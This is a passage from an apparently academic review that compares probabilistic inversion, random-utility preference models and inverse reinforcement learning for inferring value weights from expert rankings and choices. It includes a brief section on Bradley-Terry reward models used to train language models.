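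For the 13 consistent people, however, a near-perfect benchmark was guaranteed. When someone puts the two states shared by neighbouring groups in the same order both times, the two lists can always be merged, and repeating this along the chain of groups gives a single ranking of all 17 states. A distribution that gives each person's ranking a probability of 1/13 reproduces the shares exactly. Neslo and Cooke interpret the 0.999 as evidence that the population is rational in the sense of standard decision theory, but it adds no evidence of this beyond the consistency check. It does show that the algorithm had enough candidates, so the gap between 0.999 and 0.964 measures how much fit is lost by imposing the linear form.

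In the food study, the benchmark of free utilities could not reproduce all the experts' rankings until Neslo left out the ranks that only one or two experts had given a food. An exact solution must exist, because each expert supplied a single list with no repeated pairs and so could not have contradicted themselves. The failure probably came from the limited sample of candidates, since few random draws of 26 utilities resemble an expert's list.

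The benchmark was most informative in the study of countries. Free utilities reproduced all 28 shares, but a linear model with non-negative weights could not. Such a model cannot rank Mexico above Finland, because Finland scores higher on all nine of the World Economic Forum's measures of competitiveness, yet 5 of the 27 respondents preferred to invest in Mexico. Neslo and colleagues restored the fit in two ways but learned little about the weights from either.

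One way was to add a random error to each country's utility. The model then matched every share almost exactly, but the match came mostly from the errors. The mean weights all lay between 0.105 and 0.128, close to the 0.111 that each of nine equal weights would have. China's error averaged 0.96, nearly one standard deviation of an attribute, because respondents liked China much better than its scores would suggest. The other way was to allow negative weights, which also gave an almost perfect fit. But the fitted weights had standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.0, compared with 1 in the starting distribution, so here too a close fit came with very little information about the weights.

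The model in the disease study fit less well when Kurowicka and colleagues used more data. For the second group alone, it matched all 35 shares to within a few hundredths. When they combined five groups, which gave 27 diseases and 53 shares to match, some predictions were off by about 0.2, or roughly two of the 11 experts. They attribute the poorer fit to the number of constraints and the limits of computation, but the experts' reversals and real differences between the groups may also have contributed.

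### The fitted weights

Kurowicka and colleagues found "quite different" weights when they fitted the groups of diseases separately. The table compares the mean weights from the second group with those from all five groups together, with each set rescaled here to add up to 1.

| Attribute | Second group | Five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the Netherlands | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Speed of spread between animals | 0.14 | 0.07 |
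| Economic damage, animals | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Chance of transmission to humans | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Speed of spread between humans | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Severity of illness | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Mortality | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Economic damage, humans | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Public perception of the risk | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The weight on public perception falls by more than half between the two fits, though part of the drop may be due to the fits using different selections of ranks.

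Kurowicka and colleagues were surprised that economic damage had the largest weight. They suggest that its correlations with the weights on mortality (0.39) and on the speed of spread between humans (0.41) could explain this. Virtual experts who give a high weight to economic damage also tend to give high weights to those two criteria. But the correlations cannot explain why the average weight on economic damage is high, because the same correlations could occur if the average were low.

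The weights on the two attributes that concern only animals are positively correlated with each other (0.47) and negatively correlated with the weight on mortality (−0.30 and −0.49). If the rankings determine these correlations, this might mean that some experts were thinking mainly of farms and others mainly of hospitals.

The correlations in the health study should be read even more cautiously. Neslo and Cooke call several of them "rather strong", such as −0.56 between self-care and cognitive functioning, but they note that weights adding up to 1 must be negatively correlated overall. If six such weights all have the same variance, their average correlation is exactly −0.2. The average in the fitted distribution is −0.18, so the panel's overall tendency to trade attributes off against each other is no stronger than the constraint alone would produce.

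The health weights also depended on which groups went into the fit. Pain or discomfort had the largest mean weight in most of the groups when each was fitted separately, but self-care had the largest when Neslo fitted all five together. In the food study, the model fitted the safest ranks and the least safe ranks better separately than together. Neslo concludes that experts weigh the attributes differently when they look for safe foods than when they look for unsafe ones. Another possible reason is that the harm from each additional unit of an attribute grows or shrinks along the scale, in which case a linear model will find different weights at the two ends.

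The ecosystem study reports the most uneven weights. Teck and colleagues conclude that experts "primarily considered two criteria", the percentage by which a threat changes the ecosystem (mean weight 0.665) and how much of the food web it affects (0.221). But the percentage entered the model as a fraction between 0.05 and 0.75, while the affected area, on a logarithmic scale, ranged from 2.3 to 15.4. Multiplying each weight by the range of its criterion's scores in the 30 scenarios gives a fairer comparison.

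| Attribute | Range of scores | Mean weight | Weight × range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected area (logarithm) | 2.3 to 15.4 | 0.061 | 0.80 | 28% |
| Levels of the food web affected | 1 to 4 | 0.221 | 0.66 | 24% |
| Frequency (logarithm) | 1.3 to 11.8 | 0.046 | 0.48 | 17% |
| Change in the ecosystem | 0.05 to 0.75 | 0.665 | 0.47 | 17% |
| Recovery time (years) | 0.1 to 50 | 0.008 | 0.40 | 14% |

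On this measure all five attributes matter, and area matters most. Recovery time looked irrelevant only because it was measured in single years. The weights may be good for scoring new threats if the analyst keeps the same scales, but they do not show what the experts cared about. Neslo warns that the results depend on the scaling.

The ecosystem weights were fairly stable in other respects. The weight on percentage change stayed between 0.53 and 0.69 whether Teck and colleagues fitted only the first choices or up to the first four. They also gave 66 experts a coastal version of the survey and 36 an offshore version, in which eight scenarios had different names but the same scores. The weights on percentage change were 0.650 and 0.624, so the names probably had little influence.

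In the food study, the mean weights were never far from equal. Across six fits to different parts of the rankings, they ranged from 5% to 16%, while ten equal weights would be 10% each. The wide spread around these means could come largely from the starting distribution. A uniform distribution over all sets of ten weights that add up to 1 gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.09 before any rankings are used, and in the fit to all the rankings the standard deviations averaged 0.087. Flari and colleagues infer from the spread that the experts' opinions "differed considerably", which may still be true.

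### Predicting judgments left out of the fit

All the fits so far describe answers that the algorithm had already used. A stronger test is to leave some answers out and predict them, but they have to be chosen carefully. In the town, leaving out the share of residents who chose C first would test nothing, since the shares for A and B are 0.6 and 0.1 and all three must add up to 1. The analyst could instead predict the answers to a different question. The distribution fitted to the first choices predicts that 65% of residents prefer A to C, so the inconsistent 75% in the earlier example would have been a failed prediction.

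Kurowicka and colleagues fitted the second group of diseases five times, each time with a different selection of ranks.

| Ranks used in the fit | Number of shares | Error of fit | Error of validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35 | 0.22 | 0 |
| All except the fourth | 30 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Two highest and two lowest | 20 | 2.03 | 2.10 |
| Highest and lowest | 9 | 3.53 | 3.61 |
| Any that at least three experts gave a disease | 10 | 1.63 | 1.69 |

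They write that the last selection performed best on every measure, but their figures show smaller errors for the fit that left out only the fourth rank. The last selection does perform well for its size, since its ten shares lead to smaller errors here than the twenty shares for the extreme ranks. The figures can be used only to compare fits with one another, because an average difference between probabilities cannot exceed 1. The error of validation is also a less demanding test than its name suggests, because it compares each fit with the model's own fit to all 35 shares rather than with the experts' answers, although that full fit was close to the answers in this group.

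In the health study, Neslo and Cooke fitted the ranks that had received more than 30% of the votes and used the result to predict the others. Individual predictions were poor, and only averages over many ranks came close to the observed shares. Neslo and Cooke suggest that people distinguished less carefully among the states they ranked lowest. Free utilities predicted the missing shares better, so the linear form reduced predictive accuracy as well as fit. Analysts still need the linear model for the other 712 health states, because free utilities give no information about a state that nobody ranked.

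Neslo's dissertation also reverses the test, using the unpopular ranks to predict the popular ones, and the predictions are much better. Much of this improvement may come from simple subtraction. Among all 19 people, for example, 12 ranked one state first in its group, 4 ranked it second and 3 third. A model that matches the 4 and the 3, and gives the state no lower ranks, must also predict the 12, because the counts add up to 19.

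The same problem affects the ecosystem study. Teck and colleagues fitted the first four ranks, predicted how often each threat would come fifth, and found a mean difference of only 0.001 between predicted and actual shares. But both sets of shares add up to 1 over the 30 threats, so the mean difference must be almost zero however bad the predictions are. The standard error of 0.01 is more informative. If it covers all 30 threats, a typical prediction was off by about 0.05, more than the average share of 0.03.

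Neslo lists individual predictions for the smaller panel. The model predicted that 23% of experts would rank trampling by visitors fifth, and 17% did. For invasive species, it predicted 10% and the actual share was 12%. But it also predicted 23% for shipwrecks, when the actual share was 3%, and 0% for algal blooms caused by nutrient pollution, when the actual share was 8%. Across the 17 listed threats, the correlation between predicted and actual shares is about 0.6. The predictions clearly reflect the experts' preferences to some extent, but they are not accurate enough to trust for a single threat.

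For the food study, Neslo tried three ways of dividing the rankings into ranks to fit and ranks to predict. Fitting only the ranks that more than two experts had given a food reproduced those ranks perfectly but gave the worst predictions of the rest. Fitting the safer two thirds of the ranks also gave poor predictions of the other third. Fitting the least common two thirds gave the worst fit and the best predictions. Neslo chose the first division for its perfect fit. This defeats the purpose of leaving data out, which is to test a model on data it wasn't fitted to.

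In all of these tests, the same people supplied both the data for the fit and the answers to predict, so the tests can reveal a poor model of one panel's rankings but not whether the weights would hold for another panel. The overlapping groups of diseases would allow a harder test, in which the analyst fits the model to four groups and predicts the rankings in the fifth. The linear model might well have failed this test, since separate groups produced such different weights.

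### Small panels

The response shares are uncertain when a panel stands for a larger population. If 30% of all experts would rank a certain disease first, the share in a random panel has a standard error of 14 percentage points with 11 experts, 11 points with 19 and 5 points with 102. Matching the shares of 11 experts to within 0.01 therefore reproduces a good deal of chance variation. The misfits of 0.2 in the combined disease model are also less alarming, because another 11 experts could easily have given shares that differed by as much.

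The panels weren't random samples either. Flari and colleagues invited 53 specialists, and 21 completed the task. Teck and colleagues identified 240 people as suitable experts, and 107 of them responded. The researchers found no significant differences in gender or type of employer between those who took part and those who didn't, but people who accept such invitations may still have different priorities from those who decline.

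Lark (2015), in *Some properties of probability inversion algorithms to elicit expert opinion*, investigated how a panel's size, consistency and quality affect the results, and whether using the right attributes matters. Lark writes in the abstract that the findings have practical implications for designing such studies, but gives no figures there.

### New foods and new experts

The food study did the most to test its model on new material. At a workshop in York in May 2010, 34 specialists split into three groups and invented foods that they considered potentially safe or potentially unsafe, describing each by the model's ten attributes. The researchers then scored these foods with the fitted weights.

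The best of the six fits, which used only the rankings of the safest foods, placed 9 of 12 new foods correctly, compared with 6 for equal weights. According to Neslo, the model sometimes marked safe foods as unsafe but never the reverse, which is the better kind of error for a screening tool. However, the new foods' scores were close together and understated how much the groups thought the foods differed in safety. Flari and colleagues attribute this to considerations that the ten attributes did not cover.

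Equal weights are a sensible standard of comparison because, as Teck and colleagues note, they often approximate more complex weighting schemes. Among these studies, only the food study reports how well equal weights predict. The model beat them by three foods out of 12, which is encouraging but could easily be luck, especially since this was the best of six fits. The workshop also overlapped with the original panel. Ten of its 34 participants had been on that panel, and all three groups included some of them. The researchers computed the scores before the groups judged whether the model had preserved the order they had in mind, so the model's ranking may have influenced their answers.

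## Preference learning: fitting weights to choices by likelihood

Probabilistic inversion assumes that people always choose in line with their weights, so it cannot explain an expert who ranks two diseases one way and later reverses the ranking. Preference learning allows for such reversals by adding a random term to each utility.

### Utility plus a random term

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an option's value to a person varies from one moment to the next. Each comparison draws a value for option i from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and the person prefers whichever option has the higher draw. The difference between two normal draws is also normal, so

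P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/σᵢⱼ), where σᵢⱼ = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two values. These equations have more unknowns than data, as Cooke (2008) notes in *UNIBALANCE*, the manual for a program that fits several models to paired comparisons. Six options give 15 pairs, but there are already 15 correlations to estimate, in addition to the means and standard deviations. The simplest version, Thurstone C, sets the correlations to zero and makes all the standard deviations equal, which leaves only the means to estimate.

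The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive value V and assumes that

P(i over j) = Vᵢ/(Vᵢ + Vⱼ)

According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), Zermelo described this model in 1928, and Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. If V is the exponential of a utility u, the formula extends to any number of options and becomes the multinomial logit:

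P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + ... + exp(uₙ))

This is what random utilities produce when each option's random term independently follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve.

The choice between normal and Gumbel terms usually makes little difference. Cooke's 2005 paper fits both Thurstone C (normal) and Bradley-Terry (Gumbel) to invented data in which ten people compare six cars in pairs. The Bradley-Terry values, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.30, 0.22, 0.04, 0.09, 0.22 and 0.13, which are also that model's predicted shares of first choices. Thurstone C predicts shares of 0.28, 0.22, 0.04, 0.09, 0.23 and 0.14.

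To estimate value weights, the analyst replaces each free utility with the linear value model multiplied by a scale β:

uᵢ = β(w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + ...)

The scale β measures how reliably people choose the option with the highest value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. The analyst starts with trial values for the weights and the scale, calculates the probability of each possible answer, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answers people gave to get the log-likelihood. A computer then adjusts the trial values until the log-likelihood stops rising. With linear utilities, the log-likelihood has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck.

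Because weights and scale appear only as a product, raw logit coefficients can differ between groups that have the same weights. If two groups both give health a weight of w = 0.7, but one has a scale of 2 and the other a scale of 4, their coefficients on health are 1.4 and 2.8. The second group may seem to care twice as much about health, but it only chooses more consistently. *Taste or Scale?* (2026) warns that differences in consistency can look like differences in health preferences between groups. Ratios of coefficients avoid this problem because the scale cancels out.

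### One weight for the whole town

Suppose everyone in the town shares a single w. The logit then gives programmes A, B and C probabilities proportional to exp(βw), exp(0.6β) and exp(β(1 − w)). The table shows the best scale for three values of w.

| Shared w | Best scale | A | B | C | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 35% | 35% | 30% | −109.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 44% | 35% | 22% | −106.1 |
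| 1 | 0.80 | 46% | 33% | 21% | −104.9 |
| Observed shares | | 60% | 10% | 30% | −89.8 |

The best fit is at w = 1, the edge of the allowed range. This weight implies that everyone cares only about health, though 30 of the 100 residents chose the programme that scores zero on health. The model also fits badly, achieving only a quarter of the possible improvement over random guessing, which would have a log-likelihood of −109.9.

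No shared weight could do much better, because B scores 0.6 on both attributes and is therefore better than halfway between A and C. For any w, the model implies

P(B) = exp(0.1β) × √(P(A) × P(C))

so B must be at least as popular as the geometric mean of the other two. With A at 60% and C at 30%, B would need at least 42%, and it has 10%. B is a good compromise for an average resident, but the town has few average residents.

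The model can reduce the misfit only by making each person's choices very random. At a scale of 0.80, the random terms have a standard deviation of 1.6, more than the whole range of the utilities. Disagreement between residents therefore appears in the fitted model as randomness in each resident's choices.

If the analyst allows negative weights, the logit reproduces the shares perfectly, with coefficients of −6.9 on health and −7.6 on savings. According to this fit, residents dislike both health and savings and avoid B because it has the highest combined total of the two.

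### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models use the same likelihood in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to a prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to train a neural network, called a reward model, to score responses. They then train the language model to write responses with high scores.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe the standard reward model as a Bradley-Terry model in which a network computes the utility. Let r(x, y) be the network's score for response y to prompt x. If a person preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss for that comparison is

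−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. It is 0.69 if both responses have the same score, 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training changes the network's parameters to reduce the average loss, which is the same as maximising the likelihood.

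The last step of the network that Fang and colleagues use is still a linear value model, which multiplies a long list of features by weights and adds up the results. But the network learns these features from text instead of receiving scores on named attributes, so none of the weights stands for anything as clear as health or savings.

This kind of reward model normally gives each response one score for all users, just as the first fit to the town had one weight. If 70% of annotators prefer the first response, the best-fitting margin between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. That margin is the same whether every annotator slightly prefers the first response or 70% are firmly for it and 30% firmly against. Fang and colleagues write that a smaller margin absorbs the disagreement, which can hide a minority's preferences.

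Their alternative follows Thurstone and gives each response a mean reward and a standard deviation. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling all the means and all the standard deviations leaves every probability unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add labels that show whether each response exceeds a low and a high quality threshold. The probabilities of passing the two thresholds give two equations, which can be solved for the response's mean and standard deviation. In tests on four datasets where annotators disagreed, this method outperformed the alternatives. However, the labels came from other reward models or from scores given by judges, so the fitted standard deviations may partly reflect how those sources rate responses.

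### Red buses and blue buses

In the multinomial logit, the ratio of any two options' probabilities is exp(uᵢ − uⱼ), whatever other options are available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) states that the logit is the only random utility model that has it.

A standard counterexample, which goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu, concerns commuters who divide equally between driving and taking a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue, and nobody cares about the colour. The car should keep its 50%, with 25% for each colour of bus. But IIA requires the car and the red bus to remain equally popular, and the two buses are equally popular too, so the logit predicts a third for each, raising the buses' combined share from half to two thirds.

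The town example shows how this can go wrong when the options really differ. If each programme has its own free utility instead of a weighted sum of scores, the logit matches the shares of 60%, 10% and 30% for A, B and C exactly. If the town then withdraws A, the ratio of B to C has to stay at 1 to 3, so the model predicts 25% for B and 75% for C. But under the linear model without errors, all 60 residents who chose A have a w above 0.6 and therefore prefer B to C, so B would get 70%.

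Let V be the size of the group that likes an option best. Among people whose favourite is B or C, the share who prefer B is then V_B/(V_B + V_C) by definition. As Cooke explains, the Bradley-Terry model assumes in such cases that everyone else divides between B and C in the same proportion. In the town, however, A's supporters differ greatly from C's.

Neslo argues that the bus paradox comes from confusing two kinds of indifference. A third bus colour would attract more passengers if half the commuters prefer red buses and half prefer blue ones, but not if every commuter is indifferent. Both cases can produce the same 50% shares in paired comparisons when people must choose one option.

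Neslo applied probabilistic inversion to both cases. With strict preferences and 50% shares for every pair, it gave the car a third of first choices, the same share as the logit. When the data recorded that everyone was indifferent between the buses, the two buses' utilities had a correlation of 1 and the car kept about half of first choices. So probabilistic inversion with free utilities avoids the paradox only if the data include the ties. In a linear model without colour as an attribute, the buses would tie automatically.

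Neslo also claims that IIA holds in the second case, but adding the blue bus changes the shares of the car and the red bus from equal to 50% and 25%. This violates IIA as the dissertation defines it.

### Letting weights vary between people

The usual remedy is to keep the logit for each person but allow people to have different weights. In a mixed logit, the probability of an answer is the average of the logit probabilities over the weight distribution f(w):

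P(k) = ∫ P(k | w) f(w) dw

The analyst chooses a family of distributions, such as the normal, and starts with trial values for its mean and spread. A computer draws many sets of weights, calculates the logit probabilities for each set and averages them. It then adjusts the mean and spread to raise the likelihood.

A population in a mixed logit can violate IIA even though each person in it still satisfies IIA. Suppose half the commuters value the car 5 units above either bus, and the other half value either bus 5 units above the car, where the units already include the scale. After the blue bus arrives, 98.7% of the first group and 0.3% of the second choose the car, so the car's overall share is still 49.5%. Most people who take the blue bus would otherwise have taken the red one.

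A finite mixture replaces the continuous distribution with a few types of people. For the town, suppose there are two types, one with w = 1 and the other with w = 0, and that both have the same scale. The best fit puts 67% of residents in the first type, with a scale of about 5.5. It reproduces the shares of 60%, 10% and 30% exactly, and the mean weight is 0.67. The random terms have a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 1.6 in the fit with one weight.

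In this model, all ten votes for B are mistakes, because neither type likes B best but each chooses it 10% of the time. Probabilistic inversion treats those votes as genuine preferences. The mean of 0.67 depends on where the analyst placed the types. Types at 0.8 and 0.2 with a scale of 11 fit just as well, but their mean is 0.60.

More flexible versions let people differ in how random their choices are, as well as in their preferences. *Flexible Mixed Logit with Posterior Analysis* (Richter and Weeks, 2016) uses such a model to study how much British consumers would pay for a more resilient electricity grid. *Random Preference Model* (Ghaderi, Jedidi and colleagues, 2025) departs further from the standard approach. Its model starts from orderings of the options and does not assume a particular family of distributions.

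A correlated probit also represents variation, by giving the options' utilities a joint normal distribution with free means and covariances. If two options' utilities are positively correlated, people who like one option more than average tend to like the other more than average too. In the town, the utilities of A and C are w and 1 − w, so their correlation is −1. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues point out that in a logit with independent terms, a user's earlier choices do not change the predicted average utility of an option the user has not yet rated. A correlated probit can use those choices to predict later ones, but only if the data include choices among three options, because the correlations cannot be identified from choices between two.

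Neslo objects that the mixed logit imposes a pattern of dependence in advance, while probabilistic inversion infers it from the data. This overstates the difference, because an analyst can estimate the correlations between weights in a mixed logit, although the chosen family of distributions limits the possible shapes. Probabilistic inversion has no such limit, but when the answers contain no information about a correlation, the starting distribution determines it.

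### Noise or disagreement

Neslo and Cooke hold that a person's utilities determine their answer to every question. Cooke made the same argument in a 2005 paper against treating a choice as the toss of a weighted coin. If someone prefers Bach to Mozart, he argued, the probability that they choose Bach is 1. The probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model could instead describe drawing a random person from the population for each comparison. But Cooke notes that the analyst is then ignoring that the same person made many comparisons.

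That can make the results look more certain than they are. Twenty answers from one person give less information about a population than one answer each from 20 people. Statisticians have developed versions of the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models for dependent answers, and Cattelan's 2012 review covers many of them.

The two approaches are closer than the argument about coins implies. As the scale of a mixed logit grows, each person's choices become predictable. In the limit, choices vary only because people's weights differ, which is the model behind probabilistic inversion. Conversely, Shi and Estep note that inversion normally assumes that noise plays only a minor role, but that an analyst can include it as another random parameter. The study of countries in the previous section did this by adding a random error to each country's utility.

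The next table compares four fits to the same 100 first choices. "Same answer again" is the predicted share of residents who would repeat their first choice if asked again, assuming new random terms each time.

| Model | Mean w | First choices (A, B, C) | Prefer A to C | Choose B if A is withdrawn | Same answer again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, one shared weight | 1 | 46%, 33%, 21% | 69% | 62% | 37% |
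| Logit, free utilities | none | 60%, 10%, 30% | 67% | 25% | 46% |
| Logit, two types | 0.67 | 60%, 10%, 30% | 67% | 68% | 81% |
| Probabilistic inversion | 0.59 | 60%, 10%, 30% | 65% | 70% | 100% |

All four models predict similar choices between A and C, so asking residents to compare those two would hardly distinguish the models. Withdrawing A would distinguish the logit with free utilities from the other three. Repeating the original question would separate all four, because it measures noise directly.

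The reversals in the disease study rule out perfectly reliable choice, but people in the health study were consistent far more often than chance would explain. The most plausible model of real panels therefore includes both varied weights and some noise, though estimating both well requires several answers from each person.

### Both approaches on the same judgments

The program UNIBALANCE takes each person's preferences between all pairs of options and fits several models, which makes it easy to compare them directly. The models are Bradley-Terry, Thurstone's models B and C, and probabilistic inversion. Thurstone B lets the standard deviations differ slightly between options. For probabilistic inversion, each option has its own free utility, and in the starting distribution these utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

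The manual's demonstration uses comparisons of six policies. IPF reproduced all the shares to four decimal places within 100 iterations. PARFUM still had substantial errors after 1,000 iterations and needed 5,000 to reach the same accuracy. Bradley-Terry has only five free parameters to match 15 shares, so it would fit this closely only if the shares followed its formula.

Probabilistic inversion also gave a correlation for every pair of policies. The utilities of the second and sixth policies had a correlation of 0.28, while those of the first and second were almost uncorrelated. Thurstone C sets all such correlations to zero. The correlations from probabilistic inversion depend partly on its uniform starting distribution, because the comparisons alone do not determine them. UNIBALANCE reports uncertainty ranges for the likelihood models but not for probabilistic inversion. It simulates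 500 new sets of answers from the fitted Bradley-Terry or Thurstone C model, refits the model to each, and gives the range that contains the middle 90% of the estimates.

Another of Neslo's bus examples shows what a closer fit changes. Commuters, all with strict preferences, compare a car and two bus lines. The odds of preferring the car to line 1 are 1.5 to 1, and those of preferring line 1 to line 2 are about 1.22 to 1. Odds multiply along a chain in the Bradley-Terry model, so it predicts that 65% prefer the car to line 2, but in the data 80% do. The table compares Neslo's solution by probabilistic inversion with the maximum-likelihood fit of the Bradley-Terry model to the same shares.

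| | Data | Probabilistic inversion | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer car to line 1 | 60% | 60% | 66% |
| Prefer car to line 2 | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Prefer line 1 to line 2 | 55% | 55% | 61% |
| Car is first choice | not asked | 53% | 54% |
| Line 1 is first choice | not asked | 32% | 28% |
| Line 2 is first choice | not asked | 14% | 18% |

The Bradley-Terry model is off by about 6 percentage points on each pair, but the two models give almost the same share of first choices for the car. This is weak evidence that either model is right, because the choices in the three pairs are consistent with any share for the car between 40% and 60%.

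Cooke's 2005 paper gives a more extreme case. A third of a population ranks Beethoven first, Bach second and Mozart third; another third ranks them Mozart, Beethoven, Bach; and the rest rank them Bach, Mozart, Beethoven. Two thirds therefore prefer Beethoven to Bach, two thirds prefer Bach to Mozart, and two thirds prefer Mozart to Beethoven. Cooke considers it a strength of the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models that they can handle this cycle by giving all three composers the same value. But they then predict a 50% share for every pair, which hides that everybody has clear preferences. A distribution over individual utilities can reproduce the two-thirds shares exactly.

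Neslo's dissertation also compares Thurstone's models with the least informative normal distribution that matches the data. In one invented example, 60% prefer the first option to the second, 70% the second to the third, and 70% the first to the third. Normal utilities with unequal standard deviations reproduce all three shares. Thurstone C predicts 57%, 67% and 73%. Neslo reports a total squared error of 0.43 for Thurstone C, but the squared errors of these predictions sum to only 0.003. In three of the other four examples, the means listed for Thurstone C are those for data with two of the shares swapped. The dissertation therefore greatly overstates Thurstone C's error.

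These comparisons show how the models differ on the data used to fit them, but don't test predictions of new answers. Neslo and Cooke complain that such tests are not standard practice for random utility models, but health researchers have carried out a large one. In the competition described in *Choice Defines Value*, 4,074 people in the United States each answered 20 of 1,560 questions about which of two health descriptions they preferred. Eight teams used the answers to predict the results for 1,600 additional pairs, and the organisers posted the predictions online before running a second survey to check them. Researchers could test probabilistic inversion the same way, since it also predicts the share of people who will prefer each option in a new pair.

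## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring weights from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers value weights from what people do, rather than from how they judge outcomes in panels and surveys. The behaviour usually consists of a series of steps in which each action affects the choices available later. A driver's route, for example, can reveal priorities just as a ranking can, but the analyst also has to consider where the driver expected each turn to lead.

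### Markov decision processes and the inverse problem

The standard model of such behaviour is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states a person can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

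Suppose a town official can adopt a small health scheme now, or spend a year on a pilot and then adopt a full scheme. The official's reward is 0.5 for the small scheme, 0 for the pilot year and 1 for the full scheme. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the pilot route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than 0.5, so the optimal policy is to run the pilot.

Reinforcement learning starts with the rewards and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem of finding a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. When the reward depends only on the state, they showed that a policy π is optimal exactly when

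(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R lists the rewards of the states. P_π contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and P_a the same probabilities for someone who always takes action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, meaning the expected total of discounted rewards from there on. The condition therefore requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high under the observed action as under any other.

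*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that these are linear constraints on the rewards, which the analyst can calculate from the environment and the policy. Like the inequalities from a ranking, they leave a region of possible answers. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example with a small grid of white and shaded cells. The observed policy is optimal if and only if the weight on white cells, w₀, is zero or negative and the weight on shaded cells is at most 2.539w₀. Shaded cells must be at least about two and a half times as bad as white ones, but the behaviour does not narrow the weights any further.

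The region includes the point where both weights are zero. Every policy is then optimal, so zero weights fit any behaviour. Ng and Russell avoided this solution by choosing the reward that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the largest margin. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) describes this as a linear programming problem.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

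In many applications the reward is a sum of attribute scores with weights w. Let τ be a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions), and let f(τ) be the list of its attribute totals, such as the total time and fuel for a journey. The trajectory's total reward is w·f(τ), the sum of each total multiplied by its weight.

Two policies with the same expected attribute totals have the same expected reward, whatever the weights. An apprentice can therefore do as well as an expert by matching the expert's totals, without knowing the expert's weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used IRL in this way in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

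Many distributions over trajectories can have the same average totals. Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 to choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ). This is the least committed distribution, because it is as close to uniform as the averages allow. According to *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the method gives a single policy with some randomness in it, which makes it suitable for people who choose well but not perfectly. When actions have certain effects, the solution is

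P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Σ exp(w·f(τ′))

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories τ′. The weights come from the requirement to match the averages. An algorithm starts with trial weights, calculates the average totals they predict, and compares these with the observed averages. If people accumulate more of an attribute than predicted, the algorithm raises its weight, and if they accumulate less, it lowers the weight. The gap between the observed and predicted averages is also the slope of the log-likelihood, so the same procedure finds the maximum-likelihood weights.

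When actions have uncertain effects, this formula would make lucky outcomes more probable than they really are. A later version, due to Ziebart in 2010, applies the entropy only to the person's choices:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γα ln Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α)]

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α)

Here s′ is the next state, the sums run over the available actions a′, and α measures how random the choices are. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, given that the person's later choices are also random. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which allowing for this later randomness is realistic. A traveller who sometimes makes mistakes may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections that are easy to miss.

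### The town as a single decision

If there is only one decision, each trajectory is a single option, and the formula for P(τ) becomes the multinomial logit. For the 100 first choices in the town, maximum-entropy IRL therefore gives the same negative weights as the unrestricted logit, and the averages show where they come from. The programmes that residents chose have an average score of 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.66 on health and 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.36 on savings, so the model must satisfy

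P(A) + 0.6P(B) = 0.66 and P(C) + 0.6P(B) = 0.36

The three probabilities also add up to 1. Adding the two equations gives 1 + 0.2P(B) = 1.02, so P(B) is 0.1, P(A) is 0.6 and P(C) is 0.3. Matching the two averages is enough to reproduce every share, so maximising entropy doesn't change the result.

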